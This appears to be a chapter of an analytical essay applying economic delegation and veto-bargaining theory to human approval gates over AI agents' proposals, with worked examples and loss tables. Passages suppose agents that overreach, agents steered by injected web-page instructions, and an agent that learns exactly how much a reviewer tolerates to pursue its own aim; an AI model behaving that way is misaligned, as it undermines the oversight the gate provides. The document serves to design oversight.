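The outcome depends on what the principal believes when she sees a proposal above the default. In Mylovanov's construction, she infers that the state is exactly 1 − b, where the default is her ideal outcome, so she refuses. Some of the equilibria at other defaults were hard to trust because they depended on beliefs about unexpected proposals.

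Here the principal still refuses when she takes into account what the proposal reveals about the state. Suppose the agent proposes 0.95, and she reasons that only an agent who prefers 0.95 to the default of 0.9 would do so. Then the agent's ideal is above 0.925 and the state is above 0.825. Such states average 0.9125, which is closer to 0.9 than to 0.95, so she refuses. By the same calculation, she also refuses any higher proposal that some agent would prefer to the default.

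The outcome is the same if the agent keeps proposing its ideal in the highest states. In state 0.95, for example, it proposes 1.05. The principal infers the state, sees that the default of 0.9 is closer to it than the proposal is, and refuses. The agent loses nothing by asking, since a refusal leads to the decision it would otherwise have proposed. She now refuses a fifth of all proposals, each time because she has correctly inferred that the default is better for her. A gate that works as well as possible can therefore have an approval rate of 80% or 100%, depending only on whether the agent makes proposals it expects her to refuse.

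No other default reproduces the best limit. If the default were 0.7, an agent in state 0.7 that proposed its ideal of 0.8 would reveal that the default was exactly what the principal wanted, so the principal would refuse. If the default were 0.95, an agent in state 0.85 could get 0.95, which is above the limit, by provoking a refusal.

### How much the right default is worth

The table adds the new default to the earlier comparison.

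| Bias | Advice | Delegation | Gate, default 0.5 | Gate, default 1 − b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 | 0.0153 | 0.0087 |
| 0.2 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 | 0.0563 | 0.0293 |
| 0.3 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 | 0.0687 | 0.0540 |

The figures for a default of 0.5 depend on the equilibrium. At a bias of 0.1, the table uses Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium. That equilibrium does not exist at the two larger biases, so for those the table uses the one in which the principal refuses every proposal above the default. More favourable equilibria would lower these figures, but not below those in the last column. This is because the proposals she accepts at a gate, together with the default, form a menu, and no menu does better than the best limit.

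With the right default, the gate has a lower loss than advice or delegation at every bias in the table. This limits Dessein's finding that a principal usually does better to give up her veto, because he took the default as given. Mylovanov shows that a principal who can choose the default need not do worse with a veto than with any other arrangement, and he presents this result as an explanation of why Dessein and Marino reached opposite conclusions. The likelihood of different states also matters, as the earlier comparison showed.

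The gate's advantage over delegation is small when the bias is small. It reduces the expected loss by a share of (4/3)b, or about 13% at a bias of 0.1 and 40% at 0.3. An occasional mistake by the reviewer can cancel the smaller gain. If she refuses a proposal at random when b = 0.1, the resulting decision of 0.9 brings an expected loss of 0.243, 28 times her usual loss at this gate. The gate becomes worse than delegation once such mistakes affect about 0.6% of proposals. This threshold rises to about 7% at a bias of 0.2. It is about 42% at 0.3, where the gate is compared with the best alternative, ignoring the agent and choosing 0.5.

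A designer who doesn't know exactly where the default belongs should err towards the end that the agent favours. As long as the principal refuses everything above the default, she loses no more than she would under delegation if the default is anywhere between 1 − 2b and 1 + b. For b = 0.1, this range runs from 0.8 to 1.1, so she can overshoot the best default by twice as much as she can undershoot it. If the default is above 1 + b, the agent never wants it, and the gate no longer restrains the agent.

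### Why a closer agent calls for a more extreme default

As the bias shrinks from 0.5 to 0, the best default rises from 0.5 to 1. The harshest fallback therefore suits the most trustworthy agent, which seems backwards. In the clean-up example, if an agent nearly shares the user's objectives, refusing its proposal should lead to an almost total clean-up.

The reason is that this default mainly restrains the principal. When the agent's bias is 0.5, the best menu contains no useful choice, and the best default is the decision she would make without help. When the agent is well aligned, she gains by letting it choose across almost the whole range, but a moderate default is often close enough to her ideal to tempt her into refusing. The agent anticipates this and distorts its proposals, as it did between 0.4 and 0.8 when the default was 0.5. Moving the default to 0.9 removes the temptation everywhere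 except at the top of the range, where refusing benefits her.

This reasoning assumes that the agent wants more only when more is appropriate. An agent that always wants as much as possible would propose 0.9 whatever the state. The principal's expected loss would then be 0.243, almost three times her loss from ignoring the agent and choosing 0.5. An agent controlled by injected instructions could behave this way, and a refusal that triggers nearly the whole action would give the attacker most of what they wanted. In its published version, *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* argues for a veto over such agents, provided that the principal is more risk-averse than the agent about the options other than the status quo. An extreme default is therefore suitable only once she knows both the size and the kind of the agent's bias. Setting limits when she is unsure of them is a separate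 problem.

### When a refusal means that nothing happens

When the decision is how thorough a clean-up should be and a refused command doesn't run, the default is 0, or no clean-up. For an overeager agent, the default should be at the opposite end of the range.

Lubensky and Schmidbauer treat low defaults separately, using the example of a car owner who can decline a repair. The mechanic would like to sell a small service even when the car needs none, so he never wants the owner's fallback. In the running example with b = 0.1, their most informative equilibrium is the earlier one for a default of 0 without its cap at 0.9. The agent rounds its proposals to 0.1 or 0.3 in states up to 0.2 and gets its ideal in all higher states. The principal's loss is b² + (2/3)b³, or 0.0107, slightly more than under delegation.

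The trouble is that the threat of refusal constrains the agent only when little needs doing. If the state is 0.6 and the agent proposes 0.7, refusing would leave the principal 0.6 from her ideal, while accepting leaves her only 0.1 from it. So in this equilibrium the agent oversteps by the full amount in four-fifths of states, as it would without a gate. In the remaining states, the gate makes the agent round its proposals. In state 0.12, for example, it would prefer 0.22 but proposes 0.3, because she would suspect that a proposal of 0.22 was unnecessary. Similarly, a user who can only permit or stop a job will end up approving large jobs that go somewhat too far.

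A default of 0 would suit an agent that always wants to do b less than the principal would, rather than b more. By symmetry, the best default for this agent is b, so 0 is only slightly too low. With b = 0.1, a default of 0 gives the principal a loss of 0.0093, again less than under delegation. An agent that tends to stop early or leave out the tedious parts of a task can't exploit a rule under which a refusal means that no work gets done, since she will refuse only if it proposes even less.

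How often the agent proposes unnecessary actions also matters. In states below 0.1, the equilibrium with a default of 0 gives the principal a smaller loss than delegation, because the agent asks for only 0.1 instead of its ideal. In states between 0.1 and 0.2, her loss is larger than under delegation. In all other states the agent gets its ideal, as it would under delegation, so the gate does better overall when states below 0.1 are more than twice as common as states between 0.1 and 0.2. "Nothing happens" is therefore a sensible default when a large share of the actions an agent proposes turn out to be unnecessary.

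The squared loss penalises doing too much and doing too little equally, but a user can run a postponed deletion tomorrow and may never recover a deleted branch. Where doing too much can't be undone, doing nothing is a better default than these figures suggest. For the same reason, the value of 0.9 is not advice to delete files whenever a user says no. A default near the agent's end of the range is realistic only where the user would accept the result, such as a routine that moves every inactive branch to an archive from which she can restore it.

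### Agents whose bias changes direction

Mylovanov calls his general result the *veto-power principle*. In the working paper, the principle is that a gate with a suitable default can reproduce the outcome of any limit if preferences are *regular*. Preferences are regular unless the agent wants more than the principal in some state and less than she does in some higher one. They are therefore regular if the agent always wants to go further than she does, or always wants to stop sooner. The condition excludes cautious agents that lean towards the middle, doing too much when little is needed and too little when a lot is.

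In the paper's example of such an agent, its ideal decision in state s is s/2 + 1/4. It wants 0.25 in state 0 and 0.75 in state 1, and it agrees with the principal only in state 0.5. Suppose the principal permits only decisions between 1/3 and 2/3. The agent then picks 1/3 in states below 1/6, its ideal decision in states from 1/6 to 5/6, and 2/3 in states above 5/6.

Mylovanov argues that no default can reproduce this outcome. If the default lies outside the permitted range, the agent will sometimes prefer it to anything inside, so the limit fails. If it lies inside, the principal will refuse a proposal she is supposed to accept. For instance, if the default is 0.4, an agent in state 0.4 proposes 0.45. The proposal reveals the state to the principal, who refuses because the default is exactly what she wants.

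The argument holds for every default in the permitted range except 0.5. The agent's ideal is halfway between the state and 0.5. With a default of 0.5, any proposal that reveals the state is therefore half as far from the principal's ideal as the default is, and she accepts it. She also accepts 1/3 and 2/3, since each is proposed in states that are farther from 0.5 on the same side. To enforce the limit on proposals, she must refuse anything outside it, and she will if she believes that such a proposal comes from state 0.5. The working paper relies on similar beliefs in its other constructions. The example therefore fails to show that the regularity condition is necessary, although the condition may still be sufficient. In the abstract of the published article, Mylovanov makes the narrower claim that the principal can implement an optimal outcome.

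As Mylovanov points out, she would not want this limit anyway. Her loss under it is 1/36, or about 0.028, compared with 1/48, or about 0.021, if she lets the agent choose freely. Free choice is the best arrangement with this agent, and a gate with a default of 0.5 gives the same result because she never has reason to refuse. The example still shows a designer that the right default depends on the pattern of the agent's bias. The default belongs near the top of the range for an agent that overreaches, near the bottom for one that does too little, and in the middle for one that plays safe.

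### Whether both sides will play along

A gate with a default of 1 − b has several equilibria, as other gates do. In the worst, the principal refuses everything and the decision is always the default, 0.9. To refuse a proposal of 0.3, she would have to read it as evidence that the state is 0.9, but the agent prefers 0.3 to the default only when the state is below 0.5. A principal who considers when the agent would propose 0.3 will accept it.

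Lubensky and Schmidbauer give another reason to expect the good outcome. At this default, every equilibrium leads to the same decision in states from 1 − 2b upwards, so the equilibria can differ only in lower states. In those states, Mylovanov's equilibrium is better than any other for both the principal and the agent, so neither has a reason to steer towards a different one. At a default of 0.5, however, the principal and agent could reasonably disagree about which equilibrium to play.

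They may still need help reaching it. Mylovanov mentions a case in which NASA and Congress wrote down how they expected the law funding the agency to work in practice. A user can similarly tell an AI agent which kinds of proposals she intends to accept. This statement doesn't bind her, but at this default she has no reason to depart from it.

More seriously, the default has to be credible, meaning that it takes effect after a refusal even when the principal would then prefer something else. Withholding money easily meets this requirement, since the department can't spend what Congress has not released. A thorough clean-up meets it less easily, because somebody or something has to carry it out. If the user can cancel the clean-up after refusing the agent's proposal, the true default is that nothing happens, and the agent will make its proposals accordingly. If she can substitute a milder decision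 of her own, that decision becomes the true default, which is the problem that editing creates. Repeated attempts also weaken the default, because the agent's next proposal is then part of what follows a refusal.

Mylovanov writes that to make the commitment the principle requires, the principal must be able to design the default and must ensure that she has "almost no formal control over the agent's decisions". A reviewer who stays free to decide what happens after she refuses a proposal loses much of the benefit the approval step could have given her, though few people who install such a step think of it as giving up control.

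### A gate or a limit

If a limit and a well-designed gate lead to the same decisions, the limit has the advantage that it takes none of the reviewer's time and nobody can refuse a good proposal by mistake. It also usually leaves no doubt about the equilibrium, because the agent picks the permitted decision it prefers. The designer should use a limit where she can list the permitted decisions in advance and a program can enforce the list. A spending cap is the clearest case, since a payment system can compare each amount with the cap without human review.

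A gate needs only a default, so the case for one is strongest when such a list would be too long or too hard to write. Mylovanov illustrates the point with *INS v. Chadha*, the 1983 case in which the Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto, which had let Congress disallow decisions it had delegated to the executive. Justice White argued in dissent that without the veto, Congress would be left with two bad options. It could refuse to delegate and try to write laws detailed enough to cover endless special circumstances, or it could hand its lawmaking power to the executive branch and independent agencies.

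Shell commands raise the same difficulty. The best limit in the example is a single number, but commands have no numerical size, and a short one can do far more than a long one. A human reviewing proposals can judge the size of an action when she sees it, even though she could not have described every oversized action beforehand. She can do this without knowing the state, but she must understand what the proposed command would do, and the theory assumes that she can.

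Legal liability can be another reason to prefer a gate. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a principal may be liable for what her agent does outside its limit if outsiders reasonably believe the agent is acting for her. Mylovanov cites a 1982 case in which a member of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers issued an unofficial opinion that a company's product was unsafe. A competitor used the opinion to discourage sales, the company later went out of business, and the Supreme Court held the society liable. A limit on what members could say had not protected the society, because outsiders couldn't see the limit. The society then adopted a rule that someone who had not helped prepare an opinion must review and approve it before release.

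A designer can also combine the two by having a program enforce the part of the limit she can write down and sending only the remaining decisions to a reviewer. The appropriation act did this with the money for tracking visitors, leaving the department free to spend the first $180 million and requiring approval only for the rest.

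## How much discretion the reviewer should keep

Once the default is set, a designer still has to decide how much discretion to give the reviewer. Besides accepting or refusing a single proposal, the reviewer could edit proposals or choose from several that the agent submits together. Or she could have less discretion and follow a rule for refusals that she set before seeing any proposal. Each choice affects what the agent will reveal.

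### Editing a proposal

Most people who review a draft expect to be able to change it. In the running example, the bias is 0.1 and the default is 0.9. When the state is 0.4, the agent proposes 0.5, and the principal can work out the state by subtracting the bias. If she can only accept or refuse, she accepts, because the default is much further from 0.4. If she can edit, she changes the proposal to 0.4, and her loss in that one case falls from 0.01 to zero.

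An agent that expects this correction proposes 0.6 instead, so when the principal can substitute any decision, the proposal serves only as advice. Her expected loss is then at least 0.0308, compared with 0.0087 if she can't edit the proposal.

A much narrower right to edit also hurts the principal. Suppose she can impose either 0.9 or 0.5 when she rejects a proposal. If the agent kept proposing its ideal, she would replace every proposal between 0.5 and 0.7 with 0.5, because the state behind each of them is less than 0.1 from 0.5. The agent would then distort its proposals in that region. If the two sides settle into the pattern that Krishna and Morgan found, the decisions in states above 0.4 are all 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, and the principal's loss is 0.0100. She would lose the same amount by delegating, so the extra option removes the whole benefit of the gate.

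Mylovanov proves the general version in his Proposition 5. The principal can get the result of the best limit only if, among the decisions that the limit leaves to the agent, she can impose the highest and no other. In the example, she can impose 0.9 but nothing else between 0.1 and 0.9.

His proof leaves out decisions below the bias, so it does not cover a principal who wants to keep the option of stopping the job. In the running example, stopping is a decision of 0, and having that option tempts her to refuse small proposals. In one equilibrium, the agent rounds its lowest proposals to 0.1 or 0.3, as it did when the default was 0, while the default of 0.9 still caps the highest ones. Her loss is then 0.0093, compared with 0.0087 without the option to stop. The increase is small, and she has good reason to accept it where doing too much can't be undone.

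An uninformed principal gains nothing from being able to edit the agent's proposals. Mylovanov shows that approving or rejecting proposals, with one default decision for rejections, lets her achieve whatever she could by substituting her own decisions. The agent proposes what she would have changed its proposal to, and one of the decisions she would have imposed becomes the default.

That result depends on the reviewer knowing nothing that the agent doesn't. When a user corrects the folder named in a command, she gives the agent information it lacked, and an agent whose objective doesn't depend on the folder has no reason to distort its next proposal. Edits do harm when the agent can predict them from its own bias, for example when a user always cuts the agent's plans by a fifth.

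### Keeping a short list of options

Some principals can't give up the final decision, but they can make certain decisions unavailable. In *Optimal Limited Authority for Principal*, Kolotilin, Li and Li (2013) study a principal who limits herself to a list of decisions, hears the agent's recommendation and then picks whatever she likes from the list. In university tenure, for example, a university could respond to a department's recommendation by raising a lecturer's pay without granting tenure or by putting off the decision, but it commits itself to promoting people or letting them go. Companies can get the same effect by configuring management software to rule out certain transactions.

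For a bias of 0.1, their results imply that the best list is 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. In state 0.48 the agent wants 0.58, so it recommends 0.5, the nearest option. The principal infers that the state is between 0.3 and 0.5 and would like to choose 0.4. But 0.4 isn't on the list, and 0.3 and 0.5 are equally close to it, so she follows the recommendation. If she had kept 0.4 as an option, she would have chosen it, and an agent in state 0.48 would have recommended 0.7 to avoid it.

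The agent's recommendations now distinguish five ranges of states, compared with two under ordinary advice. The principal's loss falls from 0.0308 to 0.0113, and the agent's falls from 0.041 to 0.005. Every option on the list is higher than the one the principal would choose after hearing the recommendation, so she in effect accepts part of the agent's bias in return for better information.

A longer list can leave the principal worse off. If the bias is 0.11, a list of five options is still credible, but only if they are 0.22 apart, which puts the lowest at 0.06. The agent recommends that option in just 6% of states, and the principal's loss is 0.0143. Four options, at about 0.16, 0.39, 0.61 and 0.84, reduce her loss to 0.0139.

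With a squared loss, Kolotilin and colleagues find that this arrangement beats delegation once the bias exceeds about 0.197. For very small biases, the principal's loss is about a third larger than under delegation, but still far smaller than under ordinary advice. The best gate beats the list at every bias below 0.5, but the principal must be able to commit to one fallback. If she has to remain free to choose, an approval screen with a few standard responses should serve her better than a free-text box, provided that the system can't carry out any response the screen omits.

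### One proposal or a menu

So far, the agent has known the fact that matters and the principal hasn't. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2021) reverses this. In its model, the approver knows what she wants and the proposer is unsure what that is. The approver needs the proposer only to develop the options, as when a search committee finds candidates for a job, and not for any private information.

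A refusal leads to an outcome of 0, and the proposer always wants 1. For example, an agent might want to clean up an entire repository, while a refusal means it cleans up nothing. The approver's ideal is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, an assumption that keeps the arithmetic simple. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the outcome and its ideal.

If the agent makes a single proposal, the approver accepts it when her ideal is closer to it than to 0, that is, when her ideal is more than half the proposal. She therefore refuses a proposal of 1 half the time. The agent's best single proposal is 2/3, which she refuses a third of the time.

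The agent can improve on this by offering everything from 2/3 to 1. An approver who would have refused 2/3 still refuses, but one who wants 0.9 now picks 0.9 instead of settling for 2/3, which also suits the agent better. If the agent adds options below 2/3, some approvers who would have accepted 2/3 will choose less, but others who would have refused will now choose something. In this example, the agent's gain from the second group is always larger than its loss from the first, so it does best to let the approver choose anything from 0 to 1.

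| What the agent submits | Agent's loss | Approver's loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only its ideal, 1 | 0.500 | 0.083 |
| Its best single proposal, 2/3 | 0.407 | 0.037 |
| 0.59 or 1, depending on what she says first | 0.379 | 0.023 |
| The whole range from 0 to 1 | 0.333 | 0 |
| A single proposal, if it knows her ideal | 0.167 | 0.083 |

The third row shows a game that Matthews analysed in 1989. Before the agent proposes, the approver can send a nonbinding message, either threatening to refuse or indicating that she will accept. The agent responds to a threat with a compromise and otherwise proposes 1. Both sides do better than with a single proposal and no message, but worse than with the whole range.

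Kartik and colleagues show that offering the whole range is optimal for the proposer whenever higher ideals are no more common than lower ones among approvers with ideals between 0 and 1. Gaps in the menu hurt a risk-averse proposer for the same reason that they make advice worse than delegation. A gap helps the proposer only if approvers whose ideals fall inside it are much more likely to choose the option just above it than the one just below. A more risk-averse proposer gives the approver more choice, and a sufficiently risk-averse one offers the whole range even when higher ideals are more common.

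When the approver is more likely to agree with the proposer, she gets less choice. Suppose high ideals become more common, so that the probability density of an ideal v is 2v. The proposer now does best to offer only the range from 0.5 to 1. Approvers who want less than 0.25 refuse, but they are only 6% of the total, and those who want between 0.25 and 0.5 accept more than they wanted. This runs against the usual rule that closer agreement should bring more discretion. That rule applies when a principal gives an expert freedom in order to use the expert's knowledge, whereas here the proposer gives the approver freedom only because she might refuse.

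In this model, the agent therefore offers the menu that serves its own interests. An approver who knows what she wants would always like to see the whole range of options, but an agent that expects her to agree is least inclined to offer it. A designer who acts for the approver should require the agent to submit a range of options, even when the agent is confident about which one she will pick.

The last row of the table gives another reason. An agent that knows the approver's ideal is 0.3 proposes 0.6, as it did when the principal could observe the state, and she gains nothing from its work. The agent's uncertainty about what she would refuse protects her from this. An agent that learned from her past answers exactly how much she would tolerate could remove that protection, if it used this knowledge to pursue its own aim instead of hers.

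### Committing to a rule for refusals

When an agent wants as much as possible whatever the state, the principal learns nothing from it by setting a limit or offering a short list of options. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* shows that she can still learn something by committing to refuse some proposals at random.

In the paper's opening example, a policy maker can keep the status quo, adopt a mild policy or adopt an aggressive one. There are two equally likely states, and each new policy suits a different one. He gains 1 from a suitable policy, loses 3 from an unsuitable one and gets 0 from the status quo. His adviser knows the state, but in either state she gets 2 from the aggressive policy, 1 from the mild one and 0 from the status quo. If he learns nothing from her recommendation, he keeps the status quo.

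Suppose instead that he commits to approving every mild proposal and half of the aggressive ones, chosen at random. Each proposal is now worth 1 to the adviser on average, so she loses nothing by proposing the policy that suits the state. His expected payoff rises from 0 to 3/4. He needs the commitment because, if she does propose the suitable policy, each refusal leaves him worse off than approving would.

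The same idea applies when the decision is continuous. In the paper's legislative application, every state from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the legislature has a squared loss, and the committee's payoff equals the size of the policy. A refusal gives the legislature a loss of 0.2 in every state and the committee a payoff of zero. Under the best rule, the legislature approves every proposal up to 0.394 and refuses every proposal above about 0.894. It approves a proposal a between these points with probability 0.394/a, so the committee's expected payoff from any such proposal is 0.394.

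The legislature uses its veto only when the state is above a threshold of about 0.6. In lower states the committee proposes 0.394. In higher states it proposes somewhat less than the state calls for, such as 0.66 in state 0.8. This small shortfall adds almost nothing to the legislature's loss, and it lets the legislature approve more often without tempting the committee to exaggerate. The legislature's expected loss is about 0.059, compared with 0.083 if it ignored the committee and chose 0.5. To achieve this, it refuses about 15% of all proposals, even though accepting any one of them would have been better for it.

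The default in this model serves as a punishment, so it has to be bad for the agent but needn't be good for the principal. With the same states and preferences, the legislature's loss from a refusal could be anything up to 0.75, nine times its loss from choosing 0.5 without help, and the threat of refusal would still be of some use. The threat stops being useful if the state is usually so high that the legislature can just choose the average state.

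These results require the principal to be more risk-averse than the agent about the options other than the default. If she isn't, she can punish an agent for asking for a lot in a way that hurts her less. Suppose her loss is proportional to the size of the miss, while the agent's is proportional to its square. She can respond to a report of a high state with a lottery over decisions that are never above the state and average just below it. She loses almost nothing, because only the average miss matters to her, but the agent dislikes the spread. She can then get nearly her ideal outcome without using the veto. If she is more risk-averse than the agent, such a lottery hurts her more than it deters the agent, so she does better to randomise only between the default and one other decision.

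The model also assumes that a refusal affects the principal equally in every state. This fits a customer who keeps her money when she turns down a salesperson, but not a user who refuses an agent's proposed clean-up, because the clean-up is sometimes urgent and sometimes pointless.

For AI agents, the more serious weakness is that the principal has to know exactly what each proposal is worth to the agent. Because the agent's preferences are the same in every state, a rule can get it to report the state only by leaving it indifferent between its reports. If the rule is slightly off, the agent makes the same proposal every time. If the aggressive policy were worth 2.2 to the adviser instead of 2, she would always propose it, and the policy maker's expected payoff would be −0.5. If it were worth 1.8, she would always propose the mild policy, and his payoff would be −1. In both cases he would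 have done better to keep the status quo. Nobody is likely to know the preferences of a misaligned model, or of an attacker who has planted instructions in a web page, that precisely.

A human reviewer would also find it hard to follow a random draw that required her to refuse proposals she believes are good. A program could follow the rule reliably, but it would still need the right probabilities.

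### Matching the reviewer's freedom to what each side knows

How much discretion the principal should keep depends on who has the information the decision needs. If the agent knows the facts and always goes a little too far, the principal should give up editing and rely on one well-placed default. She doesn't need to commit to refusals in advance. If the decision depends on her own wishes, she should have as many options as the agent can prepare, and letting her edit them does little harm because the agent has no facts to hold back. Committing in advance to veto proposals at random makes sense only if the agent's aim never varies with the facts and the principal knows that aim precisely.

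Many tasks for AI agents involve the first two situations at once. In the case of the old branches, the user knew whether she meant only the copies on her own machine, and the agent could more easily find out which branches people still used. The models treat these kinds of knowledge separately, but they suggest an order for using them. The agent could first offer a choice of scope, such as local copies only or the server as well, and then submit one list of branches for her to accept or refuse as a whole. If she could also strike a few branches off every list because the agent tends to include too many, the agent could anticipate this and add a few more to compensate.

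## Approving or rejecting projects

The user can only approve or reject many of an AI agent's proposals, such as a request to run a particular command or send a particular payment. The agent can't ask for slightly more than it should, and the user can't reduce the request, so delegation, advice and approval compare differently than they do when the size of a proposal can vary.

Suppose a project is worth v to the principal, where v is equally likely to be any number between −1 and 1, and doing nothing is worth 0. The agent knows v and values the project at v + 0.4, so it wants to carry out every project with v above −0.4. Projects can now do good as well as harm, so this section reports gains rather than losses.

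If the principal knew v, she would carry out the half of projects worth more than 0. They are worth 0.5 on average, so her expected gain would be 0.25. Under delegation, the agent also carries out the 20% of projects worth between −0.4 and 0. These are worth −0.2 on average, which reduces her expected gain by 0.04, to 0.21.

### A reviewer who has only the proposal to go on

Suppose the agent must ask first, but the principal knows nothing about a project except that the agent has proposed it. The proposed projects range from −0.4 to 1 and average 0.3. She can't tell the harmful ones from the others, so she does best to approve them all. Her gain is therefore still 0.21, the same as when the agent didn't have to ask.

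Asking for advice gives the same result. If the agent recommends every project above −0.4, the principal follows its recommendations, and the agent has no reason to mislead her because it gets exactly what it wants. Garfagnini and colleagues prove this equivalence in a model where a project is either good or bad and the agent has imperfect evidence about which. When the principal has no evidence of her own, any advice that influences her leads to the same decisions as delegation. In the running example, advice did worse than delegation because the agent could exaggerate a little, which it can't do when there are only two decisions.

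The principal rejects every proposal if the agent's bias is large enough to make its average proposal harmful. Suppose project values are spread evenly from −3 to 1, so most projects are bad. If the agent proposes everything above −0.4, its proposals are worth 0.3 on average, and she approves them. If it proposes everything above −1.2, they are worth −0.1 on average, and she refuses them all. In this setting, advice beats delegation only when the bias is large enough for her to refuse every proposal, because delegation would let the agent carry out projects that are harmful on average.

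Garfagnini and colleagues also ask whether an agent would want to commit to a smaller bias. An agent whose recommendations already persuade the principal would not, because it would only give up projects that it wants. An agent too biased to persuade her would commit to the largest bias that she still accepts. In the example, the agent that wants every project above −1.2 would promise to propose only those above −1. A reviewer who sees only the proposal therefore gives a moderately biased agent no reason to reduce its bias, and a very biased agent reduces its bias only enough to bring the average value of its proposals to her up to zero.

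### How accurate a reviewer has to be

Most human reviewers can tell something about a proposal, but they make mistakes. Let q be the reviewer's catch rate, the share of harmful proposals that she refuses, and r her false refusal rate, the share of good proposals that she refuses. In the first example, the harmful proposals cost her 0.04 in total and the good ones bring in 0.25. If the agent's proposals stay the same, then compared with delegation

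gain from the gate = 0.04q − 0.25r − cost of review

A reviewer who refuses half of the harmful proposals and 2% of the good ones gains 0.015, before counting her time. One who refuses 15% of the harmful proposals and 3% of the good ones loses 0.0015, even without counting her time. Two-thirds of the second reviewer's refusals stop something harmful, so she would look competent to anyone who checked them one by one. But a good project adds 0.5 on average and a harmful one subtracts only 0.2, so more than five in seven of her refusals would have to be right for her review to produce a net gain.

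To break even before costs, the catch rate must be 1/b² times the false refusal rate, where b is the agent's bias. This ratio is 6.25 for a bias of 0.4, 25 for 0.2 and 100 for 0.1. It rises because an agent whose objectives are closer to the principal's makes fewer harmful proposals, and those it does make are less harmful. A reviewer who is accurate enough for a more biased agent may therefore do more harm than good with a less biased one.

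The formula assumes that the reviewer is equally likely to catch mildly harmful and very harmful proposals. A reviewer who catches only the worst half of the harmful proposals prevents a loss of 0.03, while one who catches only the mildest half prevents a loss of 0.01. A catch rate measured on glaring examples is therefore a poor guide to the catch rate on subtle ones, and vice versa.

For other tasks, the same calculation can be done for each proposal:

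gain per proposal = p × H × q − (1 − p) × G × r − k

Here p is the share of proposals that are harmful, H the average harm, G the average worth of a good proposal, and k the value of the time and effort it takes to read one. AI agents that run commands may be closer to a case where harm is rare but severe. Suppose that one proposal in a thousand is harmful and does 500 times as much damage as an ordinary proposal does good. The second reviewer, who lost value above, now gains about 4.5% of the worth of an ordinary proposal for each one she reads, so requiring her approval is worthwhile if k is less than that. The result depends heavily on how bad the worst proposals are. A user may know this even less well than her own error rates, which she could at least measure by planting known harmful proposals among ordinary ones.

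A reviewer who knew all these numbers could always approve everything, so she would never do worse than delegation, apart from the time she spends reviewing. The second reviewer does worse in the first example because the projects she refuses are worth 0.03 on average. She is right to be suspicious of them, but her evidence is too weak to justify refusing them.

### A reviewer with evidence of her own

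So far the agent has proposed the same projects whatever the reviewer does. Garfagnini and colleagues let it respond to a principal who has her own evidence, as a bank's underwriting department does when a loan officer who earns a reward for each completed loan sends it an application. They compare three arrangements:

- Under advice, the principal hears the agent's recommendation and then decides.
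- Under conditional delegation, she looks at her own evidence and either decides alone or hands the decision over.
- Under unanimous voting, the project goes ahead only if both say yes.

In their model, it makes no difference whether the two vote simultaneously or in turn, so requiring unanimity amounts to an approval step where a refusal means nothing happens.

In an example that uses their assumptions to compare the arrangements, a project is equally likely to be good or bad. A good project is worth 1 to the principal and 2 to the agent, and a bad one is worth −1 to each. Each side separately gets a reading between 0 and 1, the probability that the project is good given that side's evidence alone. The principal, deciding by herself, would carry out projects with a reading above 0.5, while the agent would carry out those above 0.33.

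| Arrangement | Agent says yes above | Principal's expected gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent decides alone | 0.33 | 0.222 |
| Principal decides alone | – | 0.250 |
| Approval gate | 0.17 | 0.284 |
| Yes-or-no advice, or conditional delegation | 0.22 | 0.293 |
| Both readings shared honestly | – | 0.333 |

Requiring approval works much better than delegation here because two independent readings are better than one. But it also makes the agent less careful. An agent that decides alone turns down projects with a reading below 0.33, whereas one that faces a reviewer proposes anything above 0.17. Its proposal matters only if the reviewer's evidence is also favourable, so it can submit doubtful projects and rely on her to screen them. If an agent is tested alone and a reviewer is then added, the share of poor proposals should be larger than in the test.

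Advice does better than the gate because it also lets the principal carry out a project that the agent recommended against. She does this only when her own reading is above 0.89, in fewer than 1% of all cases, and those cases directly account for less than a third of the improvement. The rest comes from the agent taking more care over its recommendations. Because she now goes ahead whenever her own evidence is very strong, the agent's recommendation matters only when her evidence is inconclusive, and in those cases a doubtful project is more likely to be bad. Garfagnini and colleagues prove that advice beats unanimous voting in general, so a principal with evidence of her own should be able to order an action that the agent considered and did not propose. If her screen shows only the agent's proposals, she can't do this unless she thinks of the action herself.

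Conditional delegation gives exactly the same decisions as yes-or-no advice. In the example, the principal refuses when her reading is below 0.39 and goes ahead when it is above 0.89, without consulting the agent, and lets the agent decide in between. To do better, she needs recommendations with more than two grades, such as "strongly in favour", "in favour" and "against". A third grade raises her gain in the example only from 0.293 to 0.295, though Garfagnini and colleagues show that it always helps when the evidence takes this form.

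Dessein argued for delegating to an agent with a small bias because the agent's advice would be vague. When the only decision is whether to approve or reject a project, a yes-or-no recommendation is as precise as the decision requires, so the principal has nothing to gain by giving up the final say.

### Projects that the agent drops

Marino describes an agent that becomes more cautious under review, unlike the one in the last example, which became bolder. His examples are companies where a manager needs approval before investing, and school districts in Oregon and New York, which must submit their spending proposals to the voters. In his model, the agent observes the state of the world and then proposes an investment size, which the principal accepts or rejects.

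He finds that a veto beats delegation for any feasible divergence in preferences if the veto leads the agent to shut down low-quality projects that it would otherwise carry out and if such projects are likely enough.

The running example with a default of 0 and a bias of 0.1 shows how a veto can have this effect. In Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium, the principal refuses every proposal below 0.4, because she infers from a small proposal that little needs doing. In state 0.05, the agent would like to do 0.15 but can get only 0.4 or the default of 0. The default is closer to 0.15, so the agent drops the project, as it does in every state below 0.1. The principal's average loss in those states is 0.0033, compared with 0.01 under delegation.

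The same rule hurts the principal in slightly higher states. In state 0.15, the agent would like 0.25, which is closer to 0.4 than to 0, so it inflates the project to 0.4 to get it approved. In states between 0.1 and 0.3, this raises the principal's average loss from 0.01 to 0.043. Each inflated project therefore adds, on average, five times as much to her loss as each dropped project removes. The veto beats delegation only if states below 0.1 are more than five times as common as states between 0.1 and 0.3.

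When every state is equally likely, as in Dessein's uniform case, the low states are only half as common as the ones above them, so delegation is better. Marino's ranking applies when the low states are common enough to make the veto better. The factor of five is the same for every bias small enough to allow this equilibrium, although the ranges of states grow with the bias. This fits Marino's claim that the veto's advantage doesn't depend on how far apart the two sides are.

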